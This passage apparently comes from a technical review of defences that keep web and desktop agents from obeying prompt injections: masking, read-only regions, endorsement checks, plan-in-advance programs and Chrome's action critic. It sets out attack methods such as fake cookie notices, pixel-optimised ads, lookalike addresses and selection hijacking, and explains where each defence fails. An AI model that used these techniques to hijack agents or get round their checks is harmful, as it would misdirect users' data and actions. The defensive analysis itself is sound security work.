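The researchers built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half the tasks required information from covered regions. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking multiplied the median cost per task by 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and on whether the task needed covered content. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page, since an agent might, for example,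 use a filter instead of scrolling through a long list.

They also tested 41 types of task on the real GitLab software, which they had labelled by hand. The masked agents solved most of them but had to give up on some that needed free text from a covered region, such as the name of a project's most active contributor. Once a user could approve text answers from the quarantined model, the masked agents did as well as the unmasked ones.

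The researchers tested security with their strengthened version of Evtimov and colleagues' GitLab attacks, in which the agent has to read the attacker's issue description. Another model rewrote failed attacks for up to five rounds, using the target agent's reasoning as feedback. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Without a defence, 17% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 8% with a defensive prompt and none with masking.

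The test had only 12 attacks, so 17% is about two of them, and a fall from two to zero is weak evidence on its own. The better reason to expect few successes is that the planted instructions never reach the privileged model. The researchers tested what happens when this isolation fails by leaving the issue description unmarked. The attack success rate rose to 6%, which is too close to the defensive prompt's 8% to tell whether the agent was any safer.

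### Labelling a page without reading it

Most site owners don't label their pages for agents, so the researchers also tried to generate the labels automatically with a language model. Giving the model the full page would be unsafe, because an attacker could post a comment claiming that the comment section is trustworthy, so they removed the content first. A note of its length in characters replaces a post's title, and similar placeholders replace image descriptions and the user-written parts of link addresses. The model still receives the page's tags, class names and nesting. From these and a short description of the site, it writes CSS selectors for the untrusted regions, then checks twice more for any it missed.

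The researchers compared selectors written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their own for three sites. They grouped elements by tag and class and found that the model missed no untrusted groups on Reddit, but their figures imply that it missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. The paper gives 5.8% and 8.5% because its totals also include groups that the model covered by mistake. The Booking.com result is better than one might expect, since many of the site's class names are meaningless strings of characters.

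These error rates would be good for most purposes, but they are too high for a security guarantee, because an attacker who can write in even one missed region can get text to the privileged model.

### Read-only regions

Prismata also needs no labels from the site's owner, but it produces them during the task and takes the user's request into account. It has two procedures that use the path from the top of the DOM down to each button, link or field. For an "Add to Cart" button, this path might run through the page's main area and a product panel, both written by the site's developer.

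The "action gate" uses a language model to judge whether the user's task calls for a given control. The model receives the task, the path and the control's own text, but nothing else from the page, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence its answer.

"Biba parsing" handles paths that pass through untrusted content. It is named after a 1977 security model in which trusted processes are not allowed to read less trusted data. A language model labels the path one layer at a time from the top, without seeing the layers below. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews" or a class name such as `review-card`, it marks everything underneath as untrusted. No element can have a more trusted label than its parent.

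Each procedure gives an element $e$ a level of permission, and the lower one applies:

$$\mathrm{cap}(e) = \min\big(\mathrm{cap}_{\mathrm{gate}}(e),\ \mathrm{cap}_{\mathrm{biba}}(e)\big)$$

Another model receives only the user's task and selects the kinds of author whose content the task requires. For a request to cancel a subscription, Prismata can remove all reviews and advertisements. For a request to buy the best-reviewed product, it keeps the reviews but makes them read-only by removing the identifiers the agent needs to click anything inside them. Ordinary code enforces these limits and rejects any action that an element's permissions don't allow.

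A read-only region is therefore a weaker barrier than a mask, because the model that chooses actions still reads the attacker's words. In Bob's case, it would read the customer's sentence about the Title field. If the action gate has judged that field outside Bob's task, the agent can't type there. But if Bob had asked for changes to both fields, the agent could type in either, and the sentence could still lead it to put the review in the wrong one. Villa and colleagues accept this limit and also exclude attacks such as fake reviews that promote a product when the user asked the agent to read reviews.

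The remaining danger for the labels is untrusted text that sits on the path to a control with no warning sign above it. Villa and colleagues looked for such cases in 5,664 web pages, which they labeled using language models. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1,086 had a control beneath them, and 94 of those had no earlier warning sign. They discount 79 of the 94 because these are ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. This leaves 15, or 0.017% of all the untrusted pieces.

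That percentage makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because most of the 90,408 pieces could never have affected a control. Among the 1,086 that could, about 9% had no warning sign. Attackers also choose where to write, so even one weak spot on a popular site could be useful to them.

In tests on WebArena with an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini, Prismata reduced the average success rate of three pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. Prismata could remove the pop-ups because they contained nothing the tasks required, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks inside read-only text that the agent has to use. Prismata also filters only text observations, so it would have to transfer its labels to the image to protect an agent that works from screenshots.

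### Revealing only what is trusted

Untrusted Content Masking starts with a visible page and covers whatever is labeled untrusted, so the attacker's text is exposed if its label is missing. SA-CUA, which Seip and colleagues built, instead starts with a black screen and reveals only what a rule identifies as trusted, so a missing rule hides something harmless.

SA-CUA works from the accessibility tree instead of the DOM, which allows it to cover desktop programs as well as web pages. It always shows the browser's own controls and the menus of desktop applications. For the content inside them, a language model proposes rules in four steps:

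1. Knowing only the site's address and category, it describes who runs the site and where other people can post.
2. It receives the accessibility tree with all text replaced by its length, and proposes trusted regions, such as the navigation bar.
3. It sees how many elements each rule would reveal and revises the rules.
4. It reads the actual text in each proposed region and checks whether the site's operator wrote all of it.

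The last step exposes the model to hostile text, but the model can only remove rules at that point. At worst, an attacker could persuade it to keep a bad rule. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the rules, this step reduced the number of pieces of untrusted free text left visible across 160 screens from six to zero. SA-CUA also hid more of the trusted elements, with the share rising from 54.7% to 61.8%.

Ordinary code then checks for signs of a mistake. It discards most rules that would reveal more than half of a page. It also hides an apparently trusted element if the same text appears in an untrusted one, because an attacker may have made the site repeat the attacker's text.

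SA-CUA exempts short values in fixed formats, such as prices, dates and ratings, from masking on the grounds that they can't carry an instruction. This makes masked pages more usable, but a seller can still enter a false price, and the privileged model will receive it.

### Comparing the two kinds of error

A labelling system can make two errors. It can leave untrusted content visible, which lets an attacker's text reach the privileged model, or it can hide trusted content, which may leave the agent unable to find a button. Let $U$ be the untrusted elements that can hold free text and $T$ the trusted elements, and let $V$ be everything the system leaves visible. The two error rates are

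$$\text{exposed} = \frac{|U \cap V|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{hidden} = \frac{|T \setminus V|}{|T|}$$

Seip and colleagues measured both on 160 screens from 18 web domains and 13 desktop applications. They labelled 20,744 visible elements by hand, 8,515 of them as untrusted. For comparison, they ran the automatic version of Untrusted Content Masking on the 115 screens that showed web pages. The table gives the results for those pages, in percent.

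| Model that wrote the rules | System | Untrusted free text exposed | Trusted elements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0.0 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Untrusted Content Masking | 44.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Untrusted Content Masking | 36.7 | 4.7 |

SA-CUA also exposed no untrusted free text on the desktop screens.

The differences are in the expected direction, since each system makes the error that its default allows. Their size is less certain, because Seip and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and used their own definition of untrusted content. That definition includes anything a person other than the operator can influence, so the other system may never have been meant to cover some of the "exposed" elements. Seip and colleagues also used different models from the masking researchers and counted individual elements instead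 of groups. If a system misses a type of element that appears 100 times on a page, the masking researchers count one error and Seip and colleagues count 100. None of this affects a site whose owner has labelled the pages correctly by hand.

Finding no leaks in 160 screens doesn't rule out a low leak rate. If 1% of all screens contained a leak, a random sample of that size would still contain none about 20% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the screens came from the same few sites.

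SA-CUA exposed no untrusted text, but with the weaker model it also hid 76.9% of the trusted elements on web pages, including controls that an agent might need. With GPT-5.6-Luna the figure fell to 56.3%, which suggests that better models could hide fewer trusted elements without exposing more untrusted text. For now, Untrusted Content Masking with automatic labels leaves pages much easier to use, but its guarantee doesn't hold if the labels are anywhere near as incomplete as they were in this test.

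### When the trust assumption fails

All three systems assume that the site's owner is honest. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* defends this assumption on the grounds that a malicious page can do harm as soon as it loads, so visiting one is unsafe with or without masking. It adds that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of which belong to established organisations. The paper suggests using masking on an approved list of sites and ordinary injection defences everywhere else. SA-CUA also has the user set up a list of trusted sites and contacts.

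The risk to an agent is greater than the first reason implies. A browser normally prevents a hostile page's code from reading the user's email in another tab, but an agent that has read hostile text on the page might open the email itself. A dishonest site owner can put such text in a menu or an official product description, where accurate labels would mark it as trusted. The app publishers that Li, Geng and colleagues studied could do the same. A list of approved sites reduces this risk, but it doesn't allow protected use of unfamiliar sites, and a user who wants the cheapest kettle may need to visit several.

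A hacked site is harder to guard against with a list because its address stays the same. An intruder who can edit the page's code could remove the owner's labels and expose every comment. SA-CUA doesn't rely on those labels, but the intruder could place text in a region that SA-CUA's rules reveal. Neither system's guarantees cover such intrusions.

A wrong label can expose the agent to attack even when the owner is honest and the site is secure. A faulty rule affects only one kind of element, but it may apply to thousands of pages, and an attacker who discovers it can keep using it. When Seip and colleagues applied SA-CUA's rules to a differently structured page on the same site, the rules leaked 4.8% of the untrusted free text. SA-CUA therefore reuses web rules only on pages with the same type of address, where Seip and colleagues found no leaks. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the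 harness already has a correct division of the screen, so their guarantee also depends on whoever supplies that division.

An incomplete accessibility tree mostly makes SA-CUA less useful, because anything without an entry in the tree stays black. Booking.com, for example, leaves the displayed price out of the tree and puts a copy for screen readers in a collapsed element beside it. If a system instead covered only the untrusted elements it found in the tree, untrusted text missing from the tree would remain visible in the screenshot.

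An element in the wrong place in the tree is more dangerous than a missing one. On Amazon, the tree lists a grid of products under a legal disclaimer, so a rule that trusted the disclaimer could also reveal the sellers' text. SA-CUA prevents this by checking that an element lies inside its container on the screen as well as in the tree. If it can't build a mask, it retries up to three times before abandoning the task.

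## Using untrusted information without obeying it

If Bob asks his agent to copy a customer's review, masking the review hides the text he wants copied. The same problem arises if he asks it to send a report to the address in Dana's latest email, or to install a package that someone recommended in a forum. A masked agent can find the right buttons, but it also needs a controlled way to use the masked text.

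### Biba's rule and its exceptions

Information-flow control is a computer security method that labels data and limits what the labelled data can affect. An integrity label records how much the system trusts a value's source. If a program combines several values, the result gets the lowest label among them, as in Louck's design for agent memory.

Biba's rule, which Prismata applies to web pages, concerns reading. Let $i(p)$ be the integrity level of a process $p$, and $i(x)$ that of a piece of data $x$. The process may read the data only if

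$$i(x) \geq i(p)$$

An ordinary computer-use agent breaks this rule constantly, because the same model reads untrusted text and controls the mouse. The two-model design avoids this by having the quarantined model read the text and the privileged model control the mouse. Seip and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 blog post by the programmer Simon Willison.

Applying Biba's rule without exception would prevent the privileged model from using any information from the quarantined model, making tasks like Bob's impossible. Each system in this section therefore includes some form of endorsement, a controlled step that lets untrusted information influence a trusted decision. The systems differ in what they require before allowing that influence.

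### Typed answers

The simplest requirement is that the answer fit a type chosen in advance. In the design from *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, the privileged model names a covered region, asks a question about it and specifies the answer type: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one item from a list it wrote. The quarantined model reads the region and answers, and the harness rejects any answer that doesn't fit the type.

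An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is far too little for a command. If a post tells the agent to log in again at a hostile address, the quarantined model can't pass on that address in a yes-or-no answer, even if an attacker completely controls the model's answers.

Even a one-bit answer can do harm, as Seip and colleagues point out. Suppose Bob tells his agent to refund a customer if the courier's message says the parcel is lost. The agent checks whether it does, and an attacker changes the answer from no to yes. Bob then pays a refund he didn't owe. The attacker caused this without injecting a command, by choosing between two branches that the agent had prepared for legitimate reasons.

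A long task gives the attacker more choices. An attacker who controlled the answers to ten yes-or-no questions could pick any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Every resulting action would still come from the privileged model, so the possible damage depends on what actions that model would take in response to each answer.

The masking paper calls one version of this selection hijacking. For example, an agent must choose among several repositories, and an attacker makes the quarantined model misidentify the attacker's repository as the right one. The paper suggests asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. This would catch the attacker's repository if it appears alongside the genuine one, but not if it appears alone.

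Asking about each item separately also limits how far one person can skew a summary. If the agent asks about 50 reviews in 50 fresh queries, an instruction in one review to report all the others as positive is absent from the other 49 queries. The attacker would have to write a large share of the reviews to change the overall result much.

Typed answers are too restrictive for Bob's original request, because a review isn't a number or a date. The masking design handles such cases by asking the user to approve the text, but people who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

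### CaMeL-CUA's plan in advance

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) take a stricter approach in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their system, CaMeL-CUA, adapts CaMeL, an earlier security design for agents that call tools. The privileged model never sees the screen, even in masked form. It writes a program for the whole task before the agent looks at anything, and ordinary software then runs that program.

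Since the planner can't know what will be on the screen, it has to prepare for many possibilities. Its program repeats a cycle of three operations:

1. *Observe.* The program asks the quarantined model to describe the current screen.
2. *Verify.* The program asks whether the description meets a condition that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and receives yes or no.
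3. *Act.* The program follows the branch for that answer. If the branch contains a click, a function called `find` asks the quarantined model for the coordinates of the target.

These programs are long, averaging 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on the text-based tasks of AgentDojo. In a typical run, about half the program is fallback code that never executes.

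The design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means nothing on the screen can add an instruction to the program or change the order of its steps. An attacker can still affect the data the program uses to choose a branch or locate a button. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering.

In the main example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program contains a legitimate step for closing cookie notices, so `find` returns the location of the fake one, and the click opens the attacker's site. Almost every plan for the web includes this step, so the attacker needs to know little about the user's task. In another attack, the researchers optimised the pixels of an advertisement until the quarantined model described the page plausibly but returned the wrong coordinates.

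Separate checks on the answers were unreliable. The DOM check described earlier missed some fake notices, and the optimised advertisements got past a second model even when its settings were strict enough to reject many legitimate actions.

Other tool-calling systems limit such attacks with rules about how untrusted data may be used, but CaMeL-CUA leaves these rules out. A rule can forbid `send_email` from using an address with an untrusted label. A rule for `click(412, 230)` is much harder to write because the effect of a click depends on what is at that position.

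### Checking a value against something trusted

In SA-CUA, the system that Seip and colleagues built, the privileged model must have a value from the quarantined model endorsed before reading it or using it in an action with consequences, even if the value has the right type. When the quarantined model reads an address from an email, for example, the privileged model receives only the name of a variable. It can include that variable in its final answer to the user without endorsement.

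Let $v$ be the candidate value and $c$ the trusted context, such as the user's request. A component that never sees $v$ derives a set of acceptable values $E(c)$. Ordinary code then compares the two:

$$\text{endorse } v \iff v \in E(c)$$

The order makes this secure because the attacker can change $v$ but can't influence the expected values or the comparison. If SA-CUA instead showed a model the candidate and asked whether it was right, a malicious value could include an argument for accepting it.

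In the earlier example of the lookalike address, SA-CUA would take Dana's address from Bob's contact book and compare it with the one in the email. They don't match, so the agent can't send the sales report to the attacker.

SA-CUA has several ways to derive the expected value:

| Source of the expected value | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | An email address that the user typed | The user made a mistake |
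| The model's own knowledge | The name of a well-known Python package | The model is wrong or out of date |
| The user's contact book | A colleague's address | The entry is old |
| An official package archive | A program in Ubuntu's archive | The name is genuine but isn't the program the user wanted |
| An approved website | A repository found by searching GitHub | Strangers can publish there too |

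Seip and colleagues write that an attacker can make endorsement fail but can't get a value of their choice accepted. This is true if $E(c)$ contains only the correct value, but some of their checks accept many more. For a task that installs the system monitor `htop`, for example, they check only that the name appears in Ubuntu's archive, so an attacker could apparently substitute the name of any other program there. The user would then get the wrong program, though the damage would probably be small because only trusted maintainers can add programs to the archive.

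Commands need more checking because they can combine a legitimate step with a harmful one. SA-CUA splits a command into its parts and checks what each part does. In one test task, a forum comment says to stop the computer's printing service before downloading a repository. The privileged model has declared that the task requires downloading and writing files, so SA-CUA rejects the part that stops the service. It accepts the download after confirming the repository's name.

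If the user says only "follow the instructions on screen", a stranger's text defines the whole task, and the system has nothing to check it against. SA-CUA returns such requests to the user before it starts and asks for more detail. A description such as "install the package that prints colored output to the terminal" is enough.

### SA-CUA under attack

Seip and colleagues tested their system against an undefended agent and their own adaptation of CaMeL-CUA. They used three sets of attacks:

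- 42 tasks adapted from Evtimov and colleagues, which the agent can complete without reading the planted instruction.
- 65 tasks adapted from Liao and colleagues, in which the attacker presents a harmful action as a required step.
- 78 new tasks in which the attacker substitutes a false value of the right type, such as a lookalike email address or a different repository.

They also ran 36 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 99 of the masking paper's web tasks, all without attacks. The table gives percentages for two privileged models, with Qwen3.8-27B before the slash and GPT-5.6-Luna after it.

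| Tasks | Attack success, undefended | Completed, undefended | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable instruction | 4.8 / 7.1 | 81.7 / 97.6 | 61.1 / 73.8 | 88.9 / 100.0 |
| Harmful "required" step | 46.2 / 38.5 | 95.4 / 98.5 | 18.5 / 27.7 | 86.2 / 81.5 |
| Substituted value | 43.6 / 38.5 | 53.4 / 60.3 | 18.8 / 29.5 | 50.9 / 69.2 |
| OSWorld, no attack | – | 58.3 / 58.3 | 8.3 / 8.3 | 30.6 / 38.9 |
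| Web tasks, no attack | – | 90.9 / 91.9 | 9.1 / 19.2 | 50.5 / 49.5 |

No attack succeeded against either defence. The two models' attack success rates without a defence aren't directly comparable, because Qwen had three runs per task and an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of them, while GPT-5.6-Luna had one run per task.

No substituted-value attacks succeeded against CaMeL-CUA, but this is weak evidence that its design stops them. CaMeL-CUA doesn't check whether a value is correct. It also failed about 70% to 81% of those tasks outright, so it may have avoided some attacks only by failing to act, for example by never sending an email that would have gone to the wrong person. No such attacks succeeded against SA-CUA either, and that result is more convincing because SA-CUA completed about as many of these tasks as the undefended agent, or somewhat more.

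However, these tasks suit SA-CUA. The researchers designed its checks for this range of tasks and made sure a trusted source could confirm the correct value in every substitution task. They also fixed the attacks before each run, so an attacker couldn't keep revising a value until it passed a check.

The benign tasks are therefore a better guide to ordinary use. SA-CUA completed only about half of the web tasks, compared with more than 90% for the undefended agent. Many of its failures occurred where no independent source exists. If a user asks for a laptop in good condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence of its condition.

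The masking system, by contrast, lost almost no tasks on essentially the same websites, partly because it accepts typed answers without checking that they are true. It also had correct labels for every part of the page, whereas SA-CUA had to generate its own and hid many trusted elements. The two experiments can't show how much each of these differences contributed to SA-CUA's greater loss.

SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent in successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna. Caching the fixed part of the prompt reduced the overhead to 4.2 times.

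The substitution attacks can also work on stronger models. In a small test of ten hard tasks through Anthropic's computer-use interface, with its normal safety classifiers on, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to a lookalike address.

### One program for each action

Secure-CUA, by Choudhary and colleagues, also has the agent commit to a program before reading untrusted content, but each program covers only the next action. The privileged model writes a new program after every action and can look at the masked screen before doing so. Unlike in CaMeL-CUA, it doesn't have to predict the whole task.

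For Bob's request to copy the review into the Description field, Secure-CUA works like this:

1. The harness covers the review and the advertisement with numbered boxes. Suppose the review is box 7.
2. The privileged model receives Bob's request and the masked screen. It writes a short program:

```
review = query(7, "What is the full text of this review?", str)
emit(Type("Description Field", review))
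```

3. The harness checks that the program uses only permitted operations. The program can contain simple calculations and branches, for example, but it can't import other code.
4. An interpreter runs the program. The quarantined model sees the review and the question about it, but not Bob's request.
5. The review comes back as a sealed reference. The program can pass it on or compare it with text that the privileged model has already written, but it can't read it or turn it into an instruction.
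6. The program produces one action, which is to type the contents of the reference into the Description field.
7. A grounding model finds that field on the masked screen. It doesn't receive the review either.
8. The harness checks that the target is an editable field and that the page hasn't changed. It then clicks the field, replaces the reference with the review and types it.

The customer's sentence about the Title field therefore ends up in the Description field, with the rest of the review.

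Secure-CUA also prevents the review from returning through the agent's history. It saves the masked screenshots and a record of each action, but replaces the typed text with a note of its type. It masks the review in later screenshots, even though the text is now in a trusted field.

### The two integrity conditions

Choudhary and colleagues state what this achieves as two conditions. The first, generation integrity, concerns the choice of action:

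$$a_t = f_t^{\mathrm{act}}\big(o_t^{T},\ f_t^{\mathrm{end}}(o_t^{U})\big)$$

The symbols mean:

- $t$ is the number of the step, and $a_t$ is the action that the agent chooses at that step.
- $o_t^{T}$ is the trusted part of the observation, and $o_t^{U}$ is the untrusted part.
- $f_t^{\mathrm{end}}$ is the endorsement function. It takes the untrusted part and returns only the values that the agent has asked for.
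- $f_t^{\mathrm{act}}$ is the function that builds the action from the trusted part and those values.

In Bob's case, $f_t^{\mathrm{end}}$ returns the text of the review, $v$, and $f_t^{\mathrm{act}}$ returns `Type("Description Field", v)` whatever $v$ says.

The formula alone would restrict almost nothing, since any agent's action is some function of what it observes. The restriction is that the agent must fix both functions from trusted information before it receives any untrusted values. The equation must then hold for everything an attacker could put in $o_t^{U}$.

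The second condition, grounding integrity, requires mouse and keyboard commands to act on the object that the chosen action describes, regardless of any untrusted content on the screen.

CaMeL-CUA doesn't meet the second condition, because its quarantined model locates buttons on an unmasked screen. Choudhary and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that asks the agent to upvote a particular forum post. They planted a fake moderator notice that gave misleading locations for the voting buttons. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted a different post. The program still requested the correct upvote button and followed the same branch as it would have without the attack.

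The researchers distinguish this from branch steering for that reason. The distinction is narrow, because Foerster and colleagues' definition includes attacks on `find`, and their fake cookie notice also works by making `find` return the wrong location. The new result is that an attack can succeed without affecting any branch. It comes from a single task, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

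### 6,000 runs without an attacker

Choudhary and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks Secure-CUA could still complete. They chose 400 tasks from WebArena, 100 each from a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. They ran each task five times with each of three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash), for a total of 6,000 runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
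|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 55.12% | about 140 seconds |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 seconds |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 408 seconds |

Secure-CUA came within 1.6 percentage points of the undefended agent but took about three times as long. It used only about 10% more tokens.

The results behind this average differ widely between models. With Gemini, Secure-CUA did better than the undefended agent on all four sites, by 20.4 points on the shop's administration pages. With Claude Opus 5, it did up to 13.4 points worse, depending on the site. The researchers suggest that splitting the work among several models makes crowded pages easier to handle.

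Another possible explanation is that Secure-CUA always used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to locate buttons, while the undefended agent had to find them with its own model. If Gemini was worse at this, some of Secure-CUA's gain came from better grounding. The protection itself could then reduce performance by more than 1.6 points. Giving the undefended agent the same grounding model would settle this.

The runs also show that typed answers aren't enough. Secure-CUA sent the quarantined model an average of 11 questions per task, and 47.6% of them called for free text. With one model, the share reached 85.2% on the forum. The masking system would have needed the user's approval to receive any of those free-text answers.

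### What the proof covers

Choudhary and colleagues argue that Secure-CUA blocks attacks by design, and they support this claim with a proof. They measured its usefulness in 6,000 runs, none of which contained an attack.

The proof is by induction. If both integrity conditions hold at one step, and the harness allows only commands that result from them, the attacker has no unauthorised influence on the state at the start of the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step. Because the conditions hold for all possible untrusted content, they also cover an attacker who changes the content in response to what the agent does.

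This is a strong result, but it depends on several assumptions. As with the other masking systems, the labels have to be correct. The harness, interpreter, browser and application have to work as intended. The grounding model also has to be accurate. Hiding the advertisement prevents it from misleading the model, but the model could still confuse the Title and Description boxes on its own.

An attacker can also influence the masked view slightly. Each box shows the length of the text beneath it, rounded to a multiple of five characters, so a customer can change what the privileged model sees by writing a longer review. An attacker probably couldn't put a useful command into that number, but the separation is slightly less strict than the formula implies.

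A more serious limit for Bob is that a value can satisfy the formula and still be false. Suppose he asks Secure-CUA to send the sales report to the address in Dana's latest email. The program gets the address from the quarantined model and types it into the recipient field. If the email came from the attacker's lookalike account, the program sends the report to the attacker without violating either condition. The privileged model never receives the address, so it cannot detect the misspelling.

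SA-CUA would stop this email, because its form of endorsement requires evidence that the value is correct. Secure-CUA's form only fixes in advance how the value may be used. The two could probably be combined. For example, Secure-CUA could refuse to put an address into an email until it had checked the address against Bob's contact book. It would then fail to complete some of the tasks that SA-CUA can't complete, since many values have no trusted source to check against.

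SA-CUA's zero attack success rate is mainly an empirical result, although its design gives reasons to expect few attacks to succeed. If its 185 attack tasks were a random sample of the attacks it might face, seeing no successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.6%. But the tasks aren't a random sample, and many are variations on the same scenario. For instance, forty of the substitution tasks use the same forum thread about one plugin.

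SA-CUA also doesn't protect confidential information. An agent could follow its user's instructions correctly and still reveal something private in a public post.

### Why CaMeL-CUA's results differ

CaMeL-CUA looks much worse in the papers on the newer systems than in its own paper. There, Foerster and colleagues report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small model's by up to 19%. In the newer papers, it completes 8.3% of OSWorld tasks and 13.17% of WebArena tasks.

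Most of the difference comes from the papers' counting methods. The 57% is a share of 109 tasks. Judging by the published totals, these are the tasks that an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. CaMeL-CUA solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt.

The 19% improvement also depends on repeated attempts. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model for operating screens, scored 24.4% without a defence, and CaMeL-CUA scored 29.0% when any of three attempts could count. Both figures include 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically marks as successful. Leaving those out gives a clearer comparison:

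| Test | Tasks | Completed by CaMeL-CUA |
|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues, first attempt | 339 from OSWorld | 15.0% |
| Foerster and colleagues, any of three attempts | 339 from OSWorld | 22.7% |
| Seip and colleagues | 36 from OSWorld | 8.3% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 400 from WebArena | 13.17% |

The undefended small model's score works out to 17.7% on the same 339 tasks, so CaMeL-CUA did slightly worse on its first attempt and better only with two or more attempts.

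The 15.0% success rate on a first attempt is close to the 13.17% on WebArena. Even the 8.3% may be partly bad luck, since it is three successes in 36 tasks. If the true rate were 15%, 36 random tasks would produce three or fewer successes about 19% of the time.

The other differences are harder to assess. Seip and colleagues adapted the software to their own test environment and used different planning models, and Foerster and colleagues found that the choice of planner affects the results more than anything else. Choudhary and colleagues used GPT-5, the best planner in the original tests, but allowed only one plan per run. Both groups were comparing CaMeL-CUA with a system they had designed themselves, so they had less reason to tune CaMeL-CUA carefully.

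The kind of task also has a large effect. CaMeL-CUA completed 61% to 74% of the tasks with an avoidable instruction, where the agent mostly had to post a comment or react to a post. A planner can predict those steps without seeing the screen. CaMeL-CUA did badly when it had to find information on the page and use it in a later step.

I think the first-attempt rates are the fairest measure of what a user would get. Counting the best of five attempts assumes that something can tell which attempt worked. On a real computer, a failed attempt may also send an email or change a file before the next one begins.

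## Action checks in deployed agents and how they have failed

Commercial browser agents generally let the model that chooses actions read the page, whereas the masking systems keep untrusted text away from that model. Parker (2025) acknowledges in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that reading the page makes Google Chrome's planning model inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection.

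A deployed agent needs checks that catch a bad decision before it does damage. Classifiers search the agent's input for planted instructions, and a second model may review each action the agent proposes. Other checks limit which websites the agent can use, keep it out of the user's accounts, or ask the user for approval before an important step.

### The same-origin policy

A user can safely keep their bank open in one browser tab and a stranger's website in another because of the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. A script from one origin can't read or change a page from another, even if one page displays the other inside itself in an iframe, as websites often do with advertisements.

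The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users, who can read a number in one tab and type it into another. A browser agent can do much the same. An attacker can therefore bypass the policy with a page that persuades the agent to copy data from one site to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

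A hijacked agent can also revive cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. Many sites defend against this by requiring a secret token that only their own pages contain. The token doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent opens the site's own page and submits its valid token.

### Chrome's reviewer and origin limits

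Suppose Bob asks Chrome's agent to find the ingredients in a recipe and put them in a shopping cart on another site. In the design that Parker describes, the checks work roughly like this:

1. The planning model proposes opening a website. If the site is new to the task, a gating function decides whether it is relevant to Bob's request. The gating function doesn't receive any web content.
2. Ordinary code checks any address that the planning model has written, and allows only known, public ones. Otherwise, the model could leak private information by putting it in an address.
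3. Chrome leaves out frames from origins that aren't on the approved list, so an unrelated advertisement on the recipe page never reaches the model.
4. A classifier examines the page for prompt injection while the planning model works. If it flags the content, Chrome blocks actions based on it.
5. The planning model proposes a click. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and decides whether the action serves Bob's goal.
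6. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, it can hand control back to Bob.
7. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent tries to pause and either get Bob's permission or have him complete the step.

The approved list consists of two Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read from read-only origins, and may both read from and act on read-writable origins. Let $R$ be all the origins that it may read and $W$ the ones on which it may also act. The paths by which data can move between sites are then

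$$\{(r, w) : r \in R,\ w \in W,\ r \neq w\}$$

If Bob is logged into 20 sites, an unrestricted agent could carry data along $20 \times 19 = 380$ such paths. In the recipe task, $R$ contains the recipe site and the shop, and $W$ contains only the shop, which leaves one path, from the recipe site to the shop. Even a completely hijacked planning model couldn't send Bob's bank balance to the recipe site.

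The restriction still depends on choosing the right origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant and how well that judgement withstands malicious input. The planning model, which proposes the origins, reads the attacker's page, although the gating function does not. Origin limits also do little against an attack that stays on one site, such as one that uses a stranger's email to reach the rest of Bob's inbox, because both have the same origin.

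The critic has a similar limit. It would probably veto an attempt to delete customer records while Bob was sending a report to his accountant. But if the agent tried to send the report to a lookalike address, the metadata would appear consistent with Bob's goal unless the critic could compare the address with his contacts. Parker doesn't describe such a comparison.

Google's first release tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not distinguish sites the agent could only read from sites where it could also act. Parker says Google's automated tests measure attack success rates, but he doesn't publish the rates. Google Cloud also lists the critic and the origin limits among the protections for Chrome auto browse, the feature that operates websites for the user.

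### OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

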